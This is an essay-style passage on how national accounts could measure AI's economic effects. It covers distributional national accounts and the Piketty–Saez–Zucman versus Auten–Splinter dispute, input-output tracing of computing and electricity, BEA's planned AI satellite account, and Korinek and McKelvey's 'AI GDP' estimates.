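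Household disposable income shows more directly whether money reaches people. BEA reports that Americans saved $1.00 trillion in October, at an annual rate, or 4.1 percent of their disposable income. Their disposable income was therefore about $24.4 trillion, or 74 percent of third-quarter GDP. This is much higher than labour's share because disposable income, though measured after taxes, also includes self-employment earnings, interest, dividends, rent and government benefits. Unlike labour's share, it might therefore stay high if AI displaced workers.

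### Corporate saving as a warning signal

BEA describes retained earnings as the source of much of the money for investment. But companies can save without investing and invest without saving, so their saving has to be read alongside what they build and what they borrow:

Net lending = corporate saving + depreciation − investment

A negative figure means that the company is a net borrower. Consider what the cloud company might do if it stopped paying dividends:

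| Dollars | Saving | Depreciation | Investment | Net lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces old equipment and buys back shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Puts all its profit into new data centres | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Borrows heavily to build data centres | 5 | 20 | 100 | −75 |

Corporate saving alone does not show how much a company is spending on machines. Saving is the same in the first two rows, though one company is giving cash to its shareholders and the other is doubling its spending on machines. In the last row, spending on machines is highest, but $15 of extra interest has cut saving to $5.

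Corporate saving can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies save more after a cut in profit tax, or when managers expect a recession and hold on to cash. In the total for all companies, one company's losses also offset another's saving. If a chip maker keeps $50 of profit and the AI developer that buys its chips loses $50, their combined saving is zero.

A more worrying pattern would be high corporate investment, funded by saving or borrowing, together with a long fall in household disposable income as a share of GDP. The United States has part of this pattern. Profits are at a record high and labour's share is at a record low, but private investment is only slightly higher as a share of GDP than in 2023–24, and household consumption has kept growing. The effect on households also depends on who lends the money. If American households lend the cloud company its $75, they must consume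 less now or use money that would have funded something else. If foreigners lend it, Americans can keep consuming, but part of the data centres' future income will go abroad as interest.

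## Distributional national accounts and who receives the income

Distributional national accounts divide all of a country's national income, including the profits that companies keep, among its people. National income is net domestic product plus net income from abroad. Since the individual incomes add up to the national total, economists can calculate how much of a year's growth went to the poorest half of the population and how much to the richest 1 percent.

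Gregory King produced an early distributional account by dividing England's 1688 income, consumption and saving among 26 social classes, from lords to vagrants. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018) produced a modern version for American income since 1913 in *Distributional National Accounts*.

### From tax returns to posttax income

Piketty and colleagues start from tax returns because surveys include too few of the very rich. But individual tax returns cover only about 60 percent of American national income, down from 70 percent in the late 1970s. Getting from there to the full total takes five steps:

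1. Take the income people report on their tax returns, and use surveys to add adults who don't file one.
2. Add untaxed pay, such as health insurance from an employer. Count pensions when retired people draw them, not when workers pay in.
3. Add untaxed income from property, including retained profits and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The result is pretax income.
4. Subtract all taxes, and add cash benefits and public health care to the income of the people who receive them.
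5. Divide the rest of government spending (defence, police, roads, schools) among everyone. The result is posttax income, which again adds up to national income once any government deficit has been shared out too.

Retained profits are the hardest part, because no company reports them to its shareholders as income. Piketty and colleagues use the average return on all shares:

a person's profits = value of the person's shares × (all corporate profits / value of all shares)

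If companies earn $50 billion and their shares are worth $1 trillion, distributional national accounts assign $5,000 to someone with $100,000 of shares, whether or not the companies pay it out. The value of each person's shares is estimated from the dividends and capital gains they report. These estimates would be inaccurate if rich people avoided tax by choosing companies that pay no dividends. Piketty and colleagues checked for this using the tax and estate records of people who died in 1976, when the top tax rate was 70 percent. The very richest had earned dividends of 4.7 percent on their shares, close to the average of 5.1 percent.

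The table applies the steps to an economy of ten people, nine of whom work for a company that the tenth person owns.

| Dollars | Each of the nine workers | Owner | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns | 80 | 200 | 920 |
| Untaxed pay | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Retained profits | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pretax income | 100 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Taxes | −24 | −96 | −312 |
| Cash benefits and health care | 8 | 0 | 72 |
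| Other government services | 21 | 51 | 240 |
| Posttax income | 105 | 255 | 1,200 |

The next year, the company earns another $120 and keeps it, and nothing else changes. National income rises to $1,320, so average income grows by 10 percent, although nine of the ten people have gained nothing. Total growth is the sum of each group's share of income times its growth, or 25% × 40% + 75% × 0% = 10%. Income on tax returns is still $920, so an economist who looked only at tax returns would find no growth.

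### Growth for the bottom half and the top

The American economy resembled this example between 1980 and 2014. From 1946 to 1980, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans had kept up with the average.

| Growth in real income per adult, percent | Pretax, 1946–1980 | Pretax, 1980–2014 | Posttax, 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 95 | 61 | 61 |
| Bottom 50 percent | 102 | 1 | 21 |
| Middle 40 percent | 105 | 42 | 49 |
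| Top 10 percent | 79 | 121 | 113 |
| Top 1 percent | 47 | 204 | 194 |
| Top 0.001 percent | 57 | 636 | 616 |

Piketty and colleagues found that the bottom half of US adults had an average pretax income of about $16,000 in both 1980 and 2014, adjusted for inflation, while the top 1 percent's share of national income rose from about 12 to 20 percent.

The bottom half did better after taxes and government spending. By 2014 it paid about as much in taxes as it received in cash benefits, so nearly all of its net gain from government came as health care and public services. The accounts value these at cost, so patients can appear better off if hospitals charge the government more for the same operation.

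The groups also don't contain the same people from year to year. Auten and Splinter (2024) report in *Income Inequality in the United States* that only about 40 percent of households in the top 1 percent stayed there for the next three years. Many individuals could therefore have moved up between 1980 and 2014, even though the bottom half's income was $16,000 in both years.

### The dispute over income that isn't on tax returns

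Gerald Auten, of the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, also divide national income among people, but they find a much smaller rise at the top. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* reports that the top 1 percent's share after taxes and transfers rose from 9 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2019 on Piketty and colleagues' figures, and from 8 to 9 percent on Auten and Splinter's. Between 1979 and 2019, the group's pretax share rose by 8.2 percentage points in Piketty and colleagues' updated series and by 4.4 points in Auten and Splinter's.

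Auten and Splinter are also more cheerful about the bottom half. They find that its real income per person grew by 40 percent before taxes and 66 percent after them between 1979 and 2019. (They count children and use a different price index, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table.)

Some of their corrections are uncontroversial. In 1986, Congress cut the top tax rate on individuals below the rate on corporations, and many business owners began reporting profits on their own returns instead of leaving them inside a company. This made top incomes seem to jump. Marriage also declined much more among people with lower incomes, which increased the number of tax returns and therefore the number of people in the "top 1 percent" of returns. Piketty and colleagues correct for both, in somewhat different ways.

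The two teams disagree mainly about who receives unreported income. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment from August 2026, Piketty, Saez and Zucman calculate how much each item affects the gap between the teams' estimates of the top 1 percent's share. If an item makes up 2.2 percent of national income, and one team assigns 65 percent of it to the top 1 percent while the other assigns 11 percent, their estimates will differ by 2.2 × (0.65 − 0.11), or about 1.2 percentage points.

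| Item | Percent of national income, 2019 | Percent assigned to the top 1 percent by Piketty and colleagues | Percent assigned to the top 1 percent by Auten and Splinter | Effect on the rise in the top share since 1979, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' untaxed profits | 2.2 | 65 | 11 | 1.1 |
| S corporations' untaxed profits | 1.7 | 56 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | 6.6 | 19 | 7 | 0.5 |
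| Other corporations' retained profits | 3.1 | 33 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Income inside retirement accounts | 6.7 | 10 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 28 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Government consumption (posttax only) | 15.7 | 15 | 6 | 0.8 |

(S corporations are companies whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves.)

Auten and Splinter consider unreported income the largest cause of the gap. American tax auditors find a lot of it on returns that report a business loss. Piketty and colleagues originally assigned unreported income in proportion to reported profits, which gave the top 1 percent about half of all unreported business income. Auten and Splinter think the audits justify giving them only about 15 percent.

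Piketty and colleagues reply that this lumps illegal evasion together with profits that the law exempts from tax. Evasion alone explains only 5 percent of the difference in trends. They add that the audits mostly don't examine partnerships and S corporations and so probably miss much of what the rich hide.

Legally exempt profits matter more. Suppose a partnership earns $100 before depreciation and spends it on a machine that will last ten years. If it can deduct the whole price at once, the partners report no income. National accountants deduct only $10, so they record $90 of income, which researchers must then assign to someone. In 2019, this kind of gap between taxable income and national accounts income was $411 billion for partnerships and slightly negative for sole proprietors, who run a business in their own name. Yet Auten and Splinter assigned 78 percent of the combined total according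 to sole proprietors' deductions, in effect crediting ride-share drivers with the profits of property companies and oil partnerships.

I find no good way to read those totals in Auten and Splinter's favour.

Piketty and colleagues tried several other assumptions about who owns the partnerships, and the top 1 percent received 55 to 72 percent of the untaxed profits each time.

Auten and Splinter found a mistake in how Piketty and colleagues treated retirement accounts. When people move savings from one retirement account to another, the amount can appear on their tax return, and Piketty and colleagues had used these transfers to decide who earned the income of pension funds. Because the largest transfers belong to rich people, this exaggerated the top income share. Saez and Zucman largely corrected the mistake in 2020, which lowered the top share in recent years by about 1 percentage point,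 but Auten and Splinter think the correction is incomplete. Piketty and colleagues object that Auten and Splinter assign investment income to members of unfunded pension schemes, mostly government workers, although those schemes have no investments.

Tax records don't show who benefits from government services such as the army or roads. Piketty and colleagues divide spending on these services in proportion to people's other posttax income, so that it doesn't affect inequality. Auten and Splinter divide half of it equally per person because they consider public services partly redistributive. In the ten-person economy, their rule would lower the owner's share of posttax income from 21.3 to 20.1 percent.

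However, dividing services by income can lower workers' measured income even when they use the same roads and schools as before. When the company keeps its extra $120 and taxes stay the same, the owner's income rises, so the owner is assigned a larger share of the roads and schools, and each worker's posttax income falls from $105 to about $103. To judge whether most people are better off, it would be safer to leave these services out and report them separately.

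Auten and Splinter replied in December 2023 that other assumptions change their top shares little and that the flat after-tax trend is robust (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter*, 2023). But the partnership problem is more a matter of arithmetic than of opinion, and correcting only the two items for partnerships and S corporations would raise their estimate of the increase in the top pretax share from 4.4 to about 6 percentage points. The Congressional Budget Office, which counts capital gains when people sell their assets, finds an increase of 7 points.

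Other parts of the dispute may never be resolved. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, use the dispute to return to basic questions, including what should count as income.

### Official figures and their delay

Official statisticians mostly use a narrower total. BEA divides up personal income, which includes government benefits but leaves out the profits that companies retain. Disposable personal income also subtracts taxes. The richest tenth of households received 36 percent of disposable personal income in 2024, the highest share in data that begin in 2000, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*.

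International work grew out of a 2009 report by a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which called for measures of distribution within the national accounts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then set up an expert group, and Australia was among the first countries to publish such figures. The OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, scale up household survey data to match national accounts totals and report the results by group, such as for each fifth of households. The 2025 SNA encourages countries to publish such breakdowns of household income, consumption, saving and wealth.

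Estimates from tax records take longer to produce. A follow-up paper by Auten and Splinter, also titled *Income Inequality in the United States*, extends their series to 2022. They find that pandemic relief offset most of the rise in the top 1 percent's share, and that after-tax inequality increased once the relief ended. Piketty and colleagues publish quarterly and monthly estimates before new tax records are available. BEA's 2024 figures and Auten and Splinter's series end before the large increase in AI investment in 2025.

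### AI profits and their owners on paper

Distributional accounts would show one effect of AI that GDP does not. When the grocer in the earlier example replaced staff with AI services, GDP stayed at $150 while income moved from the grocer's workers to other companies. If that income became profit, whether distributed or retained, the accounts would show workers losing income and shareholders gaining it.

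Distributional national accounts would do poorly at showing which shareholders receive the profits. Suppose one person owns $100 of shares in a chip maker that earns $15, and another owns $100 of shares in an AI developer that loses $5. The formula divides the total profit of $10 in proportion to the value of their shares, so it assigns each of them $5. Auten and Splinter's method relies mainly on dividends, so it misses profits that companies don't pay out. In 2019, Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg owned shares with about $16 billion of pretax profits behind them, but the method assigned them almost nothing because their companies paid no dividends. Piketty and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the wealth of the 400 richest Americans to match outside sources.

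Neither method counts gains that come purely from rising share prices, since national income leaves them out.

A more basic limit is that the accounts are built to assign all profit to people. Piketty and colleagues defend this by arguing that income can be real without ever reaching a bank account. That is reasonable for the owner in the ten-person economy, who could vote for a dividend or sell some shares, but less convincing for a worker whose pension fund holds shares in a company that puts all its profits into data centres. Retirement accounts have held about half of American corporate stock since 1985, up from 4 percent in 1960, so a lot of retained profit belongs to people who have no say over it and cannot spend it for years.

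The assumption fails completely when a company has no human owners. Suppose a nonprofit foundation earns the extra $120 in the ten-person economy and spends it all on computers for its own AI systems. Auten and Splinter divide the retained profits of nonprofits half equally per person and half by wages, which makes sense for a charity that serves the public. Applied to this foundation, their method would raise each worker's recorded income by $12.67. Dividing the profit in proportion to other income, as Piketty and colleagues originally did with nonprofits' income, would raise it by $10. Either way, the accounts would show broadly shared growth of 10 percent, though no person had received any of the money.

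Piketty and colleagues want the United States to create a register linking every business to its ultimate owners. Researchers can already make these links in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. A US register would settle much of the argument about who owns the profits. To find out whether people can use those profits, statisticians would also have to report how much of each group's assigned income arrived as money or services, an amount that would be zero for the foundation's $120.

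## Tracing computing and energy to household consumption

Distributional accounts trace income to the people who receive it, while input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, traces products. Economists can use it to estimate how much of an industry's output ends up in things households buy, even if households never buy from that industry directly.

### Leontief's equation

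The method starts from a table, A, of what each industry buys to produce a dollar of output. Take an economy with only two industries:

| Inputs per dollar of output | Computing industry | Goods industry |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Goods | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A goods producer spends 10 cents on computing and 30 cents on other firms' goods for every dollar of sales. The remaining 60 cents is its value added.

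Total output, x, has to cover what industries use up (Ax) and what final buyers purchase (f):

x = Ax + f, and therefore x = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up every round of the supply chain. Suppose households buy $10 of computing and $90 of goods. The two industries use another $11 of computing to fill those orders (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). Producing all the inputs for that round takes $5 more, then about $2, and so on. Including the $10 that households bought, the total is $29 of computing.

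Firms also buy $30 of computing and $10 of goods as investment. They could use the computing to train new AI models, and the goods could be servers.

| Dollars | For households | For investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bought by final buyers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Goods bought by final buyers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Computing output required | 29 | 40 | 69 |
| Goods output required | 133 | 20 | 153 |

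Households buy only $10 of the $69 of computing directly, but tracing the supply chains shows that 42 percent of the total is made for them. That is still well below their 71 percent share of GDP ($100 out of $140).

The same equation can trace electricity, water or emissions if one multiplies each industry's output by the amount it uses or emits per dollar. If the computing industry in the example uses 2 kilowatt-hours per dollar of output, it uses 138 kilowatt-hours in total, of which 58 are for households. *Environmental impacts from European food consumption can be reduced with carbon pricing* uses this method to find the damage that European households' food causes in other countries.

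This calculation treats every dollar of computing as using the same amount of electricity, which may not be accurate. If training a model uses more electricity per dollar than running a chatbot, households account for less than 42 percent of the industry's electricity use.

### Charging investment to later consumption

The other 58 percent of the computing went into investment, and some of it may benefit households later. For example, a model trained this year might answer their questions next year. Most input-output tables count investment as a separate final use, so they don't trace this later benefit to households.

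Södersten, Wood and Hertwich (2018), in *Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models*, assigned the greenhouse gas emissions from producing capital goods to the industries that use the capital, and through them to the people who consume the products. They used tables that link the industries of many countries. Producing capital goods accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's emissions. Including these emissions raised the carbon footprint of a country's consumption by up to 57 percent, and tripled it for some types of product. Emissions embodied in trade rose by up to 11 percent. According to *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, studies of this kind have raised estimates of countries' footprints by 7 to 48 percent.

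Södersten's doctoral thesis, *Endogenising capital in multi-regional input-output models* (2019), explains the method. It divides the capital in use by type of asset and by industry, which gives a second table, K, of the capital each industry uses per dollar of output. Adding K to A makes capital an input like any other:

x = (I − A − K)<sup>−1</sup>f

Here f excludes investment that K already covers. Footprints increased more for services than for other products because services such as education and public administration need a lot of buildings.

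In the two-industry economy, suppose every dollar of computing wears out 20 cents' worth of trained models and 10 cents' worth of servers, and ignore the capital that the goods industry uses. Household consumption then accounts for $40 of computing instead of $29, and net investment accounts for the remaining $29.

Some researchers charge all of a year's investment to current users instead of only depreciation, according to *Material Efficiency and Circularity Goals to Achieve a Carbon-Neutral Society by 2050*. The choice makes a very large difference:

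| Treatment of investment | Computing attributed to households, dollars | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| Left as a separate final use | 29 | 42% |
| Depreciation charged to users | 40 | 58% |
| All investment charged to users | 69 | 100% |

The 100 percent is true by construction, because households are the only final buyers left once all investment counts as an input. If an economy produced $100, of which households bought $1 and firms put the other $99 into machines, this method would attribute the whole $100 to household consumption. If households bought nothing, I − A − K would have no inverse and the calculation would fail.

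### Capital that builds more capital

Charging only depreciation avoids that absurdity, but it puts off the question. Ye, Hertwich and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the Environmental Pressures of China's Capital Development to Global Final Consumption*, spread the cost of each asset over its life:

charge in year n = δ(1 − δ)<sup>n − t</sup> × investment in year t

This is the constant-percentage depreciation that BEA uses for most assets, with δ as the yearly rate. At 40 percent, a $100 server costs the people who use its output $40 in the first year and $24 in the second.

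China acquired $36.7 trillion of capital between 1995 and 2015, and Ye and colleagues found that only 35 percent of it had been used up by the end of 2015. They attribute the rest to future consumers, on the assumption that production ultimately serves consumption. That assumption is reasonable for Chinese flats and power stations, but it can't be used to test whether data centres serve household consumption, because it presupposes that they do.

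Suppose a company uses the $100 server to train a model. The model is also an asset, so the server's first $40 becomes part of the model's cost and stays there until the model wears out. If the model is used only to design chips for the next generation of servers, the $40 moves on to those chips, and from them to the next model. The accounts balance every year, with some amount always carried forward to a future consumer. In any single year's table, this looks the same as a slow project that will eventually produce something for consumers.

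A series of tables could distinguish the two by showing whether the charges ever reach something a household buys. This test would be quicker for AI hardware than it was for Chinese infrastructure, because at a depreciation rate of 40 percent a year, 78 percent of a server's cost is charged to something within three years.

Wang, Hertwich and colleagues (2023), in *The legacy environmental footprints of manufactured capital*, estimate that making the capital in use in 2019 had released 254 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases since 1970, about five times the world's emissions in 2020. When they traced the environmental impacts of these assets to the consumption the assets supported in 2019, 60 to 70 percent went to housing, public administration and security, health, and transport. Most of the world's capital therefore seems to support recognisable human needs. But buildings and other structures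 account for more than 80 percent of the emissions from making this capital, so we can infer little about computers from this result. Wang and colleagues also assume that all capital serves consumption in the end.

### How much electricity data centres use

Applying the method to AI would require knowing how much computing there is and who uses it. Electricity is the easiest part to measure, and Ireland measures it best because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) uses meter readings. Irish data centres consumed 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before. That was 23 percent of all metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015, compared with 28 percent for homes.

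Even this figure involves some judgement. The electricity records have no category for data centres, so the CSO searches for known operators by name, reads industry reports and checks large customers individually. The figure doesn't separate AI from other computing.

Elsewhere, most figures come from models:

| Data centres' electricity use | Terawatt-hours | Share of all electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
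| Ireland, 2025 | 7.7 | 23% | Meter readings |
| World, 2025 | 485 | 1.7% | Estimate |
| United States, 2023 | 176 | 4.4% | Estimate |
| World, 2030 | 950 | About 3% | Projection |
| United States, 2030 | 649 | 11.8% | Projection |

The world figures are from the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which estimates that consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025 and by 50 percent in AI-focused data centres. The share for 2025 uses the total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

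The American estimate for 2023 is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's projection for 2030 is from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which starts from planned equipment shipments and models how much power each device will draw. The projection ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The central figure rises from 649 to 782 just from assuming that AI servers work harder and use more power when idle.

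A Harvard-led study gives a much smaller number, 82 terawatt-hours a year for 403 American data centres, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026). The study covers only very large ("hyperscale") sites.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) now wants to replace such estimates with survey data. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every data centre with a computing capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to start in 2027. It had already begun voluntary pilots in March, after identifying 196 companies with data centres in three regions (EIA, 2026). In a letter answering senators' questions, the agency's administrator had described the pilots as a step towards a mandatory national survey. But according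 to Voltgrid News, the November notice doesn't specify whether responses will be mandatory.

### Training, firms and consumers

Electricity figures show how much computing happens, but not what it is for. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI computing in the United States was worth $219 billion in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. The paper converts projections of electricity use into hours of work by each type of chip and values those hours at rental prices. The estimate is therefore what the computing would cost to rent, which differs from what companies that own their chips paid.

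Korinek and McKelvey divide the total by purpose, assuming that about half goes to research and training and half to inference, meaning running finished models for users. They base this on anecdotal evidence because data on the split is extremely limited.

There seem to be no reliable figures for how AI inference is split between consumers and firms. The IEA notes that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI. Counting paying customers doesn't help much. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from 2025 in which about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for the standard service. The rest used computing without paying for it, and some subscribers were probably using it for work.

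The number of users is an especially poor guide to computing use because tasks differ so much in the energy they need. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or under 1 percent of data centres' consumption. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query. A few thousand firms running agents all day could therefore use more computing than millions of people making simple queries.

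A rough calculation shows which of the missing numbers matters most. Suppose that two-thirds of the AI that firms use eventually goes into household consumption, about the same as households' share of American GDP, and that training counts as a separate final use. The table gives the percentage of all AI computing that would then serve households.

| Share of computing used for training | All inference is for firms | Half is for consumers | All inference is for consumers |
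|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47 | 58 | 70 |
| 50% | 33 | 42 | 50 |
| 70% | 20 | 25 | 30 |

If half of computing is used for training, the household share is between 33 and 50 percent however the rest is split between consumers and firms, because much of what firms use reaches households anyway. The share used for training matters more, since raising it from 30 to 70 percent cuts the household share by more than half. These percentages are not estimates of the true share. If AI firms mostly sell to one another, or to companies that build data centres, much less than two-thirds of their output will reach households.

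### Why the tables can't yet answer the question

The American tables have no product category for AI, which hides AI spending and can also cause statisticians to attribute it to the wrong buyers. Suppose one category contains $80 of web hosting sold to shops and $20 of AI computing sold to developers who train models with it. A statistician who sees only the combined category will find that shops buy 80 percent of it, and will attribute $16 of the AI computing to shops that bought none.

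To fix this, statisticians need sales of AI computing by type of customer. Highfill and colleagues looked for existing data and found that American trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in a 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported spending money on it, but the foundation has not asked the question regularly. The cloud companies could supply better figures, though they don't currently separate AI from their other cloud revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 65 percent of the world cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, so data from these three would cover most of it.

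Input-output tables also arrive late. Södersten's 2019 thesis analysed investment in 2007, and Ye and colleagues, in 2021, used tables that ended in 2015. Such delays do little harm when studying buildings, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the physical amount of AI computing in the United States grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so even a two-year-old table would describe a very different industry. Companies' payment records could update the tables faster. Meter readings are available even sooner. For example, CSO published quarterly figures for 2025 in July 2026. Coyle and Poquiz consider national electricity output a useful indicator of AI use in the meantime.

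Much computing also crosses borders. When a household in France uses a chatbot that runs in Virginia, electricity used in the United States serves French consumption. About half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, but Carpinelli and colleagues explain that nobody outside the companies knows how this translates into revenue by country, partly because subsidiaries in different countries set the prices they charge one another. Ireland's meters can't show whether a data centre's customers are Irish, either. Tracing this computing would take trade statistics that list it separately and record where the customer is. Researchers could then add it to the international tables, which are still coarse. The database that Ye and colleagues used, for example, divides each country's economy into 200 products.

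Computing that nobody sells is the hardest to trace. Meta has data centres on the scale of the big cloud companies but uses them mainly for its own applications. If it trains a model there, statisticians can at least estimate the investment from its costs. If it uses the finished model to choose which advertisements to show, there is no purchase to enter in table A. The only complete record is the company's own log of what its chips were doing. Statisticians would need companies to report chip-hours or electricity under four headings: training, the company's own operations, services to other firms, and services to consumers. EIA could ask for this in its new survey, since it will already be collecting data from each site. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice, and the agency is accepting comments until January 26, 2027.

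## Separate accounts for the AI economy

The American tables mix AI with web hosting, ordinary software and other products. A satellite account could separate it. Such an account regroups figures from the national accounts around one subject without changing GDP. BEA already compiles satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy (1.8 percent of GDP in 2022). In January 2025, Highfill and colleagues explained how it could build one for AI.

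### From product categories to an AI account

The work starts from the supply and use tables. The supply table, the counterpart of the use table, lists which industries make each product. There are three steps:

1. Choose the product categories that contain AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest chips, software, computing services and research.
2. Estimate how much of each category is AI.
3. Use the tables to find which industries produced that share, and how much value added, pay and employment went with it.

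This example uses an economy with a GDP of $4,000 and assumes that AI products generate as much value added per dollar of output as other products in their category.

| Dollars | Total output | AI share | AI output | Value added per dollar of output | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Software and computing services | 500 | 20% | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
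| Research | 200 | 25% | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Total | 800 | | 190 | | 120 |

AI production is 3 percent of GDP if AI makes up 20 percent of software and computing services, and 3.75 percent if it makes up 30 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that share, for which the data are poor. Highfill and colleagues suggest buying revenue figures from the market research firm IDC, which may cost too much, or reading company filings, which may not separate American production from foreign. Official job statistics count data scientists and database architects, but many of them do work other than AI, so the counts give at best an upper limit on AI employment.

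The third step's assumption could also mislead. If an AI developer employs far fewer people per dollar of sales than an ordinary software publisher, the account will overstate the developer's employment and payroll. Anyone using the account to see whether AI was moving income away from workers would then underestimate the shift.

Satellite accounts can overlap. Software would count towards both the AI economy and the digital economy, which BEA put at 10 percent of GDP in 2022, so adding the two together would count software twice.

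### BEA's promised figures

In April, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) restated the account's aims: to show how much AI production adds to growth, which industries do that production and how many people they employ. In June, BEA's director announced that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). The statistics would cover algorithm development, energy use, data-centre construction and other activities. The 2025 paper had left open whether to include construction.

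The statistics don't seem to have appeared yet. A BEA web page updated after September 29 still lists them as planned for release in 2026 and gives no numbers. BEA now calls their subject the "SI economy", because an executive order of that date directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In early September, BEA's *Release Schedule* had no entry for the statistics, though BEA sometimes publishes experimental estimates as working papers.

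Delay would not be surprising because, according to the 2025 paper, a new satellite account often takes years and needs its own staff, purchased data and usually money from Congress. The closest existing model is also out of date, since the figures on BEA's *Digital Economy* page cover only 2017 to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

Without separate accounts for AI, economists currently rely on indirect estimates. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's effects from data on whole industries. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output.

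### The AI island

Korinek and McKelvey have estimated what they call "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that is its own country. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and invests in its own models. Its GDP is everything it produces minus what it imports.

They assume that their $219 billion estimate for American AI computing in 2025 was split equally between training models and serving users. The training half, $109.6 billion, is the island's investment in its models. They multiply the other half by 1.5 to get $164.4 billion of sales, because companies charge more for AI services than the computing costs. The markup pays for the models and the software around them.

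They subtract the island's imports from this. They estimate data-centre labour from the number of staff per rack of equipment, and power from industrial electricity prices. For the engineers who build and run the services, they assume a cost equal to 10 percent of that of the computing that serves users.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
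| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Power | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Service labour | −1.9 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

AI GDP grew by about 145 percent each year, before adjusting for prices and quality. In 2025 it was about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines, or 0.8 percent of American GDP. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that official GDP already includes what people and firms pay for AI, so AI GDP isn't an addition to it.

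Imported chips add nothing to the sum, because installing one raises the island's investment and its imports by the same amount. BEA's figures will not be comparable with AI GDP, because BEA intends to count data-centre construction as part of the AI economy, while Korinek and McKelvey treat it as something the island buys from people.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. He says he did this research in his other roles, at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Very high growth figures could benefit an AI company, but the paper states its assumptions openly, so others can change them and redo the calculation.

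### Growth of 2,600 percent a year

Korinek and McKelvey adjust for quality using two deflators, which measure how fast the price of a fixed amount of output changes.

The deflator for AI services uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. It tracks the price of the cheapest model in each performance tier from month to month. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97 percent a year. But models' answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the same task took more tokens. Adjusted for this, the price of AI services fell by 94 percent a year.

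The deflator for training uses research on how quickly algorithms improve. The computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year, so the same chips can do almost three times as much training as they could a year earlier.

The growth rates for 2024 follow in four steps:

1. Spending on computing for AI services rose to 2.45 times its 2023 level while prices fell to a sixteenth, so the real volume of services rose to about 39 times its 2023 level.
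2. The physical amount of computing rose to 3.1 times its previous level. With better algorithms, real training output rose to nearly 9 times.
3. Giving services and training equal weight, AI production rose to about 24 times its previous level, which is growth of 2,300 percent.
4. Adding the markup on services and subtracting power and labour, which grew much more slowly, raises the growth of real AI GDP to 2,600 percent.

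The result for 2025 is almost the same. For comparison, Korinek and McKelvey note that statisticians consider it unusually fast when quality-adjusted prices fall 20 to 30 percent a year, even for products such as semiconductors.

Growth at this rate over two years puts AI GDP in 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about the size of the entire American economy. This result is odd because nobody received benefits on that scale.

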